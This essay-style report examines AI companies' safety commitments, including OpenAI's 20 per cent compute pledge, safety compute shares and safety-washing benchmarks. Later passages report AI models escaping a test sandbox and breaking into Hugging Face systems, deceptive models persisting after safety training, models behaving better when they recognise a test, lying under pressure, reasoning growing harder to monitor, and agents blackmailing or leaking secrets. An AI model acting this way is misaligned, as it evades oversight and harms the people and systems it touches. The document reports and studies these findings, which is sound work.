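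Nearly two years later, in April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that the team had actually received between 1 and 2 per cent of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. The passage is quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team said that most of this compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Tech Brew's summary left out the "most". If the four were counting chips, the team's share of computing power was even lower, because older chips do less work.

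Two per cent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 is about 2,060 H100-equivalents, a tenth of a 20 per cent share. Even 2 per cent of its compute at the end of 2024, when the team no longer existed, is only about 7,700. So if the New Yorker's figure is right, the team got far less than a constant 20 per cent, and probably less than 5 per cent a year. But Kahn's source imagined OpenAI giving the team only 1 or 2 per cent in the early years and honouring most of the pledge at the end.

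### How good are the sources?

All the numbers in these accounts, and the claims about refused requests and old chips, come from unnamed sources. The New Yorker's four sources may include some of Fortune's six, so together they may be fewer than ten people. They may also have had grievances that readers cannot judge.

But they had good reasons to stay anonymous. They told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested equity (shares already earned) from anyone who criticised it after leaving. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that the company had never used it. The accounts also agree across two publications and two years, and they match what Leike said under his own name. It is hard to see how they could all be wrong that the team got far less than a fifth.

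There is less evidence about OpenAI's intentions. According to the New Yorker, Leike complained to Murati about the compute, and she told him to stop pressing the matter because the commitment had never been realistic. thezvi took this as confirmation that the project "was always fake". He is right if OpenAI's leaders knew in July 2023 that they could not spare the compute, and in that case the pledge was insincere. But Murati's reported remark does not establish when anyone reached that view. The people who made the pledge may have been careless rather than deceitful, promising the compute without asking whoever allocated the chips. A memo or compute budget from the summer of 2023 would help settle this, but none has become public.

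She had a point about the cost. The New Yorker estimated that the pledged compute could be worth more than a billion dollars. OpenAI also needs some of its chips to serve customers, so a fifth of its total compute would have been more than a fifth of what was left for research. But OpenAI could have worked this out before announcing the pledge.

Leike, who had by then joined Anthropic, told the magazine that the effort was "a pretty effective retention tool". This is better evidence than most critics offer that a safety agenda can help a company keep its staff, because he helped to run the team and put his name to the remark. But it is his judgement of the effect, and it doesn't prove that OpenAI made the pledge for that purpose.

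### OpenAI's replies

Altman and Brockman answered Leike within a day or so. They wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating" its safety work as its models improved and that delaying a release for safety was acceptable. Axios quoted nothing from them about compute.

In a US Senate (2024) letter dated 22 July, five senators, including Brian Schatz, asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20 per cent of its computing resources on AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking and, if it did not plan to honour the commitment, what percentage it was spending. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years and had always intended it to cover safety work across the company rather than one team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*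 (2024). He did not say how much compute it had used so far.

The next day Altman wrote on X that "as we said last july" OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The post appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next AI model*.

Kwon was right that OpenAI's July 2023 announcement did not reserve the compute for a single team. Critics who say that OpenAI promised it all to Leike and Sutskever's group leave out the line about many teams. But the announcement was about superintelligence, and OpenAI explicitly distinguished that work from making its current products safe. Under the 2024 version of the commitment, the company could count testing a new chatbot before release, or the systems that catch people misusing it, and it would have done much of this work anyway.

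In another respect, Altman appeared to promise far more than the original statement had. He left out the words "secured to date", so the promise seemed to cover a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. At the end of 2025 that would have been about 349,000 H100-equivalents, some seventeen times a fifth of the 2023 stock. He probably did not mean to enlarge the promise, since Kwon's letter a day earlier had referred to the resources OpenAI "had secured". Anyone checking whether the company kept its promise would still have to decide which of the two statements to use.

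### Why nobody outside can settle it

To check the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured on 5 July 2023, which the company has never disclosed. Epoch AI's estimate, published more than three years later, is for compute in use at the end of December 2023. An outsider would also need a schedule. Without one, OpenAI can answer any report of a shortfall until July 2027 by saying that the rest is still to come. OpenAI disbanded the team about ten months into the four-year period.

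Regular reporting would have made up for much of this, but OpenAI did not provide it. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), published in February, reported progress on promises the company had made at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul. It described OpenAI's safety teams, its outside testing and a $10 million fund for safety research that OpenAI had helped set up with other developers. It gave no figure for the compute spent on safety and did not mention the 20 per cent pledge. The pledge was not one of the summit commitments, so OpenAI broke no rule by leaving it out. But senators had asked about it only seven months earlier, and the report was an obvious place to answer them.

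The unnamed sources' accounts cannot prove that OpenAI broke the weakest form of its pledge, which let it deliver most of the compute late. Kwon's assurance cannot show that OpenAI is keeping the pledge either. The weakest form has also become very easy to meet. If it amounts to 20,600 H100-years of work, OpenAI could complete it in a little over four days using all the compute it had at the end of 2025.

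## How much compute and staff do the companies give to safety now?

The clearest published figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute it used for AI research and development during one week of July 2026. OpenAI has given two percentages, but all three figures measure different things, and none covers Google DeepMind. The public evidence on staffing consists of a columnist's rough estimate, an archive of job advertisements and an announcement that Anthropic was moving engineers to safety work.

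### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research compute in a sample week, and 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI carried out itself, according to a Reuters report by Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July. The figures come from Anthropic's post of 17 September 2026, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The post proposes that developers report how much of their AI R&D the AI does itself, how well they oversee their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and how they allocate compute, and it gives Anthropic's own results as a first example.

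The 6 per cent excludes the compute that Anthropic uses to serve customers, so safety research takes a smaller share of the company's total compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an imaginary company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, 4 per cent on research that does almost nothing for capabilities, and 4 per cent on classifiers that detect misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the non-capabilities research is safety research, the company could truthfully report that safety takes 4 per cent of its compute, 6 per cent of its R&D compute or, with the classifiers, 8 per cent of its compute.

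News reports soon disagreed about what the percentages measured. Reuters and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* both describe the 12 per cent as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven R&D, which is the likelier reading. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, says that 6 to 12 per cent of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring", which is a larger total and a narrower activity. EconoTimes took the 12 per cent to mean that AI-driven research used 12 per cent of all R&D compute.

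When compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capabilities work, and for that reason called its estimate conservative. Splitting that compute evenly would have produced a higher safety share. But research that mostly served safety and also made models somewhat more capable would presumably still count as safety, and a stricter rule would exclude it from the safety share.

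Anthropic also chose the week, categorized the work and calculated the results itself. One week is a short sample because the company's research compute depends heavily on whether it is training a large model at the time. Anthropic plans to publish the measurements regularly, and a series of them would be much more informative than the first alone.

Anthropic's claim that commercial success pays for safety research can now be partly tested. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, an annual rate of just under $40 billion. If R&D takes a fifth of that and safety takes about 6 per cent of R&D compute, as it did in one week in July, safety compute costs about $480 million a year, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill three years earlier. R&D's true share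 may well be higher than a fifth. So the amount of safety compute has very probably grown with the business, which fits Anthropic's claim, but one week of data can't show whether safety's share has grown too.

### OpenAI's two percentages

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking skills when they escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had paused some frontier training and shifted resources towards safety.

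OpenAI's new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by whatever it covers, and OpenAI says it will not pass the cost on to customers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). The figure matches the one in OpenAI's 2023 pledge, but the two are unrelated. If the system covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would use about 2 per cent of the total. Even if it covered everything, monitoring would take a sixth of the enlarged total rather than a fifth. The compute is also used to watch AI systems at work, which may prevent accidents without teaching anyone how to align a more powerful model.

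In September, MIT Technology Review reported a different percentage from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, who said that 5 to 10 per cent of compute had moved from training new models to safety. This figure is the size of the shift, so it does not show how much compute safety had before or has now. Its earlier share could have been almost nothing or a quarter.

Chen had made a broader claim in February, when ten current and former employees described OpenAI as moving resources from experimental work to ChatGPT. He replied that "long-term, foundational research" still took the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment, The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). That majority could include a lot of safety research or very little. OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing credits, so the company presumably has records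 that could show how much.

| Figure | Who gave it | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 per cent | Anthropic | 13 to 20 July 2026 | Safety work as a share of AI R&D compute |
| 5 to 10 per cent | Mark Chen of OpenAI | Reported in September 2026 | A move from training new models to safety |
| About 20 per cent | OpenAI | Announced in August 2026 | Extra compute needed to monitor the riskiest work, as a share of that work's cost |

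A single company could report all three numbers accurately. Suppose it has 100 units of compute and uses 60 of them for R&D. In July it spends 3.6 units on safety research, which is 6 per cent of R&D. In August it moves 5 units, or 5 per cent of its compute, from training to safety. It also starts monitoring 20 units of risky work, which uses another 4 units, or 20 per cent of the compute being monitored. Its compute for safety in the broadest sense has risen from 3.6 units to 12.6, but an outsider could not work that out from the three percentages. The table therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic does more for safety.

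### Staff

Olson (2026) wrote in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which suggests a few hundred people. She called her figures a rough estimate, and judged that spending on safety roles looked like a rounding error beside the money spent making the systems more powerful.

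The spending comparison is weaker evidence against the companies than it seems, because chips now cost them far more than staff do. Three hundred safety researchers at a million dollars each would cost $300 million a year, less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual rate of spending on compute and infrastructure. Three thousand capabilities researchers on the same pay would come to under 8 per cent. Comparing safety staff with capabilities staff would be fairer, and a ratio of one to ten would still support Olson's complaint.

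Any outside headcount also depends on which jobs count as safety work. A broad count could include security engineers who protect models from theft, policy staff who write usage rules, and trust-and-safety teams that catch fraudsters, while a narrow one would include only alignment researchers. The dispute over the 80,000 Hours job board was about the same problem.

Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of the jobs that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise, last updated on 25 November, and a separate database of staff numbers at leading AI companies. Its overview of these data gives no count of safety roles, so a researcher would have to read and sort the advertisements to get one. The archive could help show changes over time, for example if safety roles fell from a tenth of a company's advertisements to a twentieth while it was promoting its safety work. But advertisements don't show who already works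 at a company, and a single advertisement can be for one job or for twenty.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was transferring engineers to safety work. The company gives up other work by doing this if those engineers would otherwise have built products or trained models. Like Chen's percentage, though, the transfer is a change, and its importance depends on how many people were already doing safety work and how long the newcomers stay. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model, so some engineers may have had less to do and may go back when training starts.

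Google DeepMind is missing from both Epoch AI's hiring archive and the compute figures. It would also be harder to measure than the other two because its parent, Google, also uses its chips for search, advertising and cloud customers. Safety's share of compute would look tiny or substantial depending on whether it was calculated from all of Google's compute or only DeepMind's.

A questionnaire can reduce these problems because every company answers the same questions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades developers on their safety practices, and its company survey includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But each grade combines many things, so a company can earn a good one for its policies and reporting while spending a small share of its compute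 on safety.

### Is compute a fair measure of safety research?

Anthropic reasonably pointed out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Designing a test for deception or reading through a model's mistakes can take a skilled person months but few chips, while training a new model takes an enormous number. A company could therefore double its safety staff without much changing the share of its compute that goes to safety.

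But that is a reason to publish staff numbers as well, and none of the three measurements Anthropic proposed in September counts safety staff. The point also does not apply to all safety research. OpenAI's superalignment team ran short of compute, and Anthropic's own case for building frontier models implies that serious safety research needs a lot of it.

Work that improves both safety and capabilities is harder to count, because the way it is classified can raise or lower the safety total. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic's July estimate used a looser rule, which required overlapping work to be counted as capabilities only if it served both aims equally. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, RLHF would count as capabilities work, and much alignment research that makes models better at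 following instructions probably would too.

Dean and Larsen drew the line there because they want to limit how fast AI improves, and companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capabilities research as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) had the same aim in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They preferred to count harmless work as capabilities rather than let capabilities work escape the limit, and they treated work that uses little compute as negligible. They noted that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capabilities, but they rejected it partly because they thought companies should be free to use their remaining compute to improve safety. They were willing to drop the exemption for narrow safety work, though, if officials found the boundary too hard to police.

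These choices make sense for a speed limit on AI development, but they are a poor measure of how much a company does for safety. The expert work that Anthropic mentions, which uses little compute, hardly affects the speed of AI development but may matter a great deal to safety. A rule that counts every doubtful case as capabilities would also understate the effort of a sincere company. Companies could fairly complain if regulators adopted such a definition and journalists used the results to rank them by their commitment to safety. But companies that choose the definition themselves can overstate their effort, since nearly any improvement to a chatbot can pass as safety work.

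### What share would be enough?

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option that would require a company to devote at least, for example, 70 per cent of its compute to running models for outside customers and 25 per cent to "transparent safety compute". If both are shares of the company's total compute, at most 5 per cent would remain for capabilities research and everything else. If the 25 per cent applies only to the 30 per cent left after serving customers, it would be 7.5 per cent of the total. A law would have to specify which total the 25 per cent refers to.

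The same proposal also offers the option of a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on outside customers. That would stop them from improving their models, but taken literally it would also leave no compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap.

A post on LessWrong in November 2026 also proposed 25 per cent, and would have companies reach it by a stated level of capability. One advantage of a capability level over a date is that a company whose models improve faster would have to act sooner. But the rule would depend on accurate capability tests, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to dispute the result. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, would instead identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company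 crossed one, policy would give it incentives to move resources either to safety research or to making existing AI more widely useful. The second choice would slow the risky research without requiring any increase in safety work.

According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's September post mentioned reserving resources for safety as one way that compute measurements could help pace AI development. The company also wrote that it expected its own numbers to change if developers coordinated to slow down. That is a fair point, since a company that moves a quarter of its research compute to safety on its own may fall behind rivals that don't. It also means that the 6 per cent reflects what Anthropic thinks it can give to safety in a race, which may be less than its leaders think the problem deserves.

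People who disagree about the right share of compute for safety often disagree about how hard alignment is. In the optimistic scenario of Anthropic's 2023 agenda, 6 per cent of research compute might be plenty. A company that takes the intermediate scenario seriously has to explain why 6 per cent is enough for a large scientific effort. In the pessimistic scenario, no amount of safety compute would solve the problem. Amodei leaned towards the first two scenarios in his November essay, arguing that the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi agreed that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems, but thought that Amodei had asserted more than he had argued about what comes later.

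Gan (2026) tried to work out what extra compute for safety research would achieve and who should give up that compute, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In this economic model, a company divides a growing stock of compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the chance of catastrophe. A regulator tries to make that chance as small as possible without making customers too much worse off or delaying any new capability beyond a deadline.

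Moving compute from capabilities research to safety delays new capabilities, while moving it from customers does not. The delay gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each step, but it also prolongs the world's exposure to existing systems and makes customers wait longer for better services. Gan found that if those later services are valuable enough, the extra compute for safety should come from customers alone, and otherwise it should come from capabilities research as well.

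Under the model's standard assumptions, moving resources from serving customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent with a lower starting probability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by less than one percentage point more. The starting probabilities are assumptions, so these results don't measure how dangerous AI is, but they suggest that a company can improve safety considerably without slowing its capabilities research, provided its customers accept worse service.

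Gan also finds that, under the standard assumptions, the company should spend the customers' compute on safety early, whereas OpenAI's 2023 pledge allowed late delivery. Committing to a fixed share before anyone knows which safety techniques will work does little harm in the model, unless safety research also advances capabilities. Developers most often cite that kind of research when critics say they do too little, so a rule for a minimum share would need a strict definition of safety research before Gan's finding about early commitment applied.

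The model also assumes that more compute produces more safety knowledge. If good researchers and ideas are scarcer than chips, extra compute would achieve less than Gan predicts. A company could then meet a 25 per cent minimum by running large experiments that taught it little.

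## Does the research the companies publish match their agendas?

The companies' research mostly matches their agendas in subject matter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish on many of the problems their agendas name, although by mid-2024 they had concentrated on a few and left others almost untouched. This match doesn't show whether the work makes models safer. Critics' best evidence that research is mislabelled as safety work comes from a 2024 study of the benchmarks researchers use to show progress.

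### Which problems get papers

Delaney and colleagues analysed the companies' incentives and also counted their safety papers. They searched the three companies' websites and a public archive of preprints for work published between January 2022 and July 2024. They included a paper from the archive only if its title contained certain safety terms and its first author worked for one of the companies. They read titles and abstracts, assigned each of the 80 papers they kept to one category, and checked their choices with a language model.

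| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better ways to train models on people's judgements) | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 |
| Safety evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies) | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design (building AI in some fundamentally safer way) | 2 |
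| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms (simple models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 |

The top four categories hold 69 of the 80 papers. The largest, with 31 papers, includes RLHF and its descendants, which critics often call product development, as well as early work on supervising AI whose answers people can no longer check.

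Anthropic's research matches its agenda best. Its 2023 plan made mechanistic interpretability one of six research directions, and Anthropic wrote 12 of the papers on the subject that Delaney and colleagues counted. They give the total as 19 in their table and 17 in their passage about Anthropic. They expected this work to do little for a company's reputation with customers, though it might help with hiring, and suggested that Anthropic's values and history could explain the emphasis better than commercial incentives.

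In its superalignment announcement, OpenAI said it planned to test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them. A year later, the three companies together had published one such paper, and Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic's researchers with pioneering the approach. OpenAI's team did publish on its central problem, how people can supervise superhuman AI, in a December 2023 paper that used a weak model supervising a stronger one as a stand-in. The team produced one substantial paper on its main question and little on the rest, as one would expect given that it was short of compute and lasted ten months.

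The count found no papers on controlling untrusted AIs, but it ended nine months before Google DeepMind published its agenda, which proposes treating the model as a possible enemy inside the company. Only a newer count could show whether papers followed. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up this work if outsiders showed that it was promising, but they did not expect the same of model organisms, multi-agent safety or safety by design.

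On multi-agent safety, DeepMind's agenda roughly matches the count of its papers. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of the agenda, including those from AI systems interacting, and Delaney and colleagues found no DeepMind papers on such interactions. Anyone who objects to that gap is objecting to the agenda itself. The count of zero is too low, though. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI agents, and it has a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems. Delaney and colleagues acknowledged that their search missed such work when the first author worked elsewhere, the company's website did not link to it or the title lacked the right words. An earlier version of their count also left out relevant papers because of faulty code.

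The count also misses research that companies don't publish. A paper on defending models against attack can help attackers get round those defences, so companies have a legitimate reason to keep robustness research private. They may also hold back safety work that would help competitors build better models, or not bother to write some work up. The count is therefore good evidence that a company worked on a topic, but finding no papers is poor evidence that it did not.

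### How much of the published research is about safety?

Delaney and colleagues left capabilities papers out, so their count cannot show what share of research goes to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a blog post, tries to estimate that share. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Google's language model Gemini estimated from each item's title alone how likely it was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The blogger then rounded each safety estimate to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

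The share was rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at Google DeepMind, but falling at Anthropic. The fall was steady enough that the author concluded Anthropic owed its reputation for safety mostly to what it did around 2023. The author also offered a less damaging explanation, that Anthropic's product staff had begun to publish more while its safety research carried on as before.

The result for Anthropic may be wrong because the search was incomplete. When the author reposted the post on a discussion site, a reader pointed out that much of Anthropic's alignment research appears only on a separate website, which the program had not covered. The reader listed 15 examples and thought there were many more. If half of the 86 posts were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share from 50 to 57 per cent. The author agreed that the count needed a second version.

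Comparisons between the companies are weaker still. OpenAI chooses a few results for its blog, while DeepMind's index lists ordinary papers, including scientific work unrelated to its chatbots. Another reader raised a deeper objection, that frontier developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. If a company had 10 safety projects and 90 capabilities projects, and published all of the former and a tenth of the latter, an outsider would count 10 safety papers out of 19 and conclude that more than half of its research was on safety. The author replied that successful capabilities results should surface within about six months, but the reader's objection is stronger, because trade secrets are most valuable while they are new.

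In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to help sort generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. The companies produced 383 papers on safety and reliability, against 2,157 on generative AI. Safety's share of the companies' papers is 15 per cent if the 2,157 excludes the safety papers, the only reading on which the study's overall total adds up, and 18 per cent if it includes them. The universities' share is 12 or 13 per cent on the same two readings. The companies' share is slightly larger, although concealing capabilities research inflates it here too.

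Strauss and colleagues were more worried about what the papers covered. Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and left bias and ethics largely to academics. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with risks such as persuasion, misinformation, or errors in medical and financial settings, compared with 6 per cent of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to business incentives, since a company has little reason to publicise harm that its product is already doing. That is plausible, but a two-point difference is small for an explanation that applies only to companies. Academics also lack the data for such research, because the companies hold the records of how people use their systems.

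The developers could fairly answer that a concentration on alignment and testing follows from their agendas, which are mostly about misalignment and catastrophic misuse. This answer is weaker for Anthropic, which had made the effects of AI on society one of its six research directions.

### The benchmark study

A paper can address a problem named in an agenda and still be capabilities research labeled as safety research. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, Ren and colleagues looked for a way to detect this with data. They asked whether models score better on a safety benchmark simply because they are more capable.

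They started with a table of 26 chatbots and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because of the way its creators marked it. Next they used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the rows differ most. If z_ij is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and w_j is the weight that the analysis assigns to that benchmark, then

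capability score of model i = w_1 z_i1 + w_2 z_i2 + … + w_12 z_i12

This one number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation among the chatbots. The large model Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

They then ran the same chatbots on the safety benchmarks, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between each benchmark and the capability score. This statistic compares two rankings. It is 100 per cent when the models come in the same order on both, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −100 per cent when one order reverses the other. For n models without ties the formula is

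ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety, then Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9, or 90 per cent.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. The table gives some of the results.

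| Benchmark or measure | What counts as a good result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | Being as confident as one's accuracy justifies | 20.1% |
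| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology questions | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared scores with the compute used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it. A developer could raise its score on TruthfulQA or ETHICS by training a larger model and advertise the rise as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this mislabelling because the benchmark is named for a separate quality, but its score mostly reflects the general ability that developers were already improving. They think safety research should make models safer than ordinary development would.

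In their main text, Ren and colleagues identified only one case of a developer reporting scores that track capability as a safety result. The case involved BBQ, a test of social bias in which the accompanying passage answers some questions but not others. Ren and colleagues saw the answerable questions as a contrast to the others rather than a measure of bias, and found that scores on them had a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability. Google DeepMind reported those scores as a safety result. Ren and colleagues called this a mistake, and nothing they found shows that it was deliberate. They also claimed that companies often safety-wash for the sake of appearances, but they did not investigate anyone's motives.

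The results also bear on human feedback research, the largest group in Delaney and colleagues' count. Much of this work is open to the charge of safety-washing, because benchmarks of human preference and of supervising stronger models were among those that tracked capability most closely. But a benchmark that misleads when a company compares this year's model with last year's can still be useful for comparing two supervision methods on the same model, since capability is then held fixed, at least at the start. Ren and colleagues conceded this for one measure of calibration, but thought that people would not follow rules about proper use once a benchmark became popular.

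### Objections and later tests

A reader raised a serious objection to the researchers' own summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. Correlations across existing models reflect how AI has developed so far. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training, so capability and safety scores would rise together even if the safety training alone caused the safety gains. If developers began removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the negative correlation for WMDP could turn positive without any change in the benchmark. The reader added that somebody could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include.

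One of the researchers accepted most of this. The researcher wrote that the correlations do not show cause and might not hold for later models, but are a practical starting point for deciding which problems will persist as models grow. The method works best among models trained by similar recipes. Another reader noticed that a benchmark can correlate strongly with capability while its scores hardly vary, which gives a developer little to boast about. The researcher largely agreed.

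A safety gain can also be real when it correlates highly with general capabilities. A model that makes fewer medical errors because it knows more medicine is safer for patients, but its developer cannot honestly claim that its safety programme produced the improvement. Ren and colleagues would go further and leave such problems to capabilities researchers. That makes sense for allocating scarce safety money, but it assumes that progress will arrive before anyone gets hurt.

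Researchers have since tried to build tests whose scores do not depend mainly on capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first elicited a model's belief, then pressured the model to state something else, and counted a lie when the statement contradicted the belief. Accuracy rose with training compute, but honesty did not reliably rise with it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also measured accuracy and honesty separately. With extended reasoning on, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was accurate 86 per cent of the time but honest only 69 per cent of the time. Its honesty rose to 74 per cent with extended reasoning off.

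By contrast, *DeepSight* (2026) later found that larger open models did better on MASK. Models with up to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 0.40, and larger ones averaged 0.47. The larger models also did better on two other tests of honesty and deception. Splitting models into large and small is cruder than measuring a correlation, and the groups may differ in their training as well as their size. Still, MASK was designed to separate honesty from ability, and it may not do so for every set of models.

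In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents and found that more capable models, as measured by two knowledge tests, did better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60). More capable models did worse on fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail people or leak secrets, but this correlation was −0.44 across 21 models and only −0.16 across 40. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks (−0.64 among seven models) vanished among 18. Small samples can produce strong correlations by chance, which is also a concern for a study of 26 chatbots, though less so for its strongest results. The analysis was exploratory, and Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark.

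Models with similar capability also differed in safety depending on who had built them. One model from the French developer Mistral blackmailed or leaked in 85 per cent of decisions, while one from OpenAI did so in 1 per cent. The comparison cannot identify the cause, but the developers' own choices probably contributed.

The largest replication so far, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), partly confirms the 2024 result. It ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks labelled ethics, bias, privacy or unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others carrying the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation was strongly negative, which suggests that more capable models do not automatically do better on them. Refusing harmful requests was an exception. Models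 that refused more of these also tended to refuse harmless ones, and neither tendency simply reflected capability.

In the earlier study, Ren and colleagues found bias mostly unrelated to capability. Desai and colleagues disagree, though the choice of measure may explain some of the difference. They found that overall accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning scores than with other bias tests. One BBQ question mentions that Maria and John go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get this wrong through prejudice or careless reading. Desai and colleagues also found that how researchers score a test can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge resembled one another, whatever they were meant to measure.

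Together these studies give reason to doubt any single safety score that rises from one model to the next, but not to dismiss safety research as a whole. Ren and colleagues left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency, so their method doesn't assess mechanistic interpretability, the second-largest group of papers.

### Bad news about their own models

AI companies publish some safety results that make their own models look worse, which they would have little reason to do if they published only to look good. Delaney and colleagues thought that building deceptive models for study went against a company's interests, because it could alarm the public, invite regulation and create legal liability by proving that the company knew of a danger. But Anthropic's researchers trained models to deceive, and reported in 2024 that the models generally kept deceiving after standard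 safety training.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of training meant to stop models from secretly working against their developers' intentions. The models misbehaved less often after the training. But OpenAI and Apollo also reported that the rate at which a model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they recognised a test.

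OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. This was a more damaging admission, because the company relies on reading that reasoning to check what its models are doing. These two results are unlikely to be advertisements for how powerful a model is, though that is a fair suspicion about some warnings. Customers don't want a model that behaves better when it suspects a test, or one whose developer finds it harder to supervise.

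Anthropic has also documented criminals using Claude for recruitment fraud, writing malware and running networks of fake social media accounts. Strauss and colleagues cited these disclosures and complained that they had not led to proportionate research on safeguards for systems already in use. A company can admit a problem without fixing it, and fixing it is usually the greater burden.

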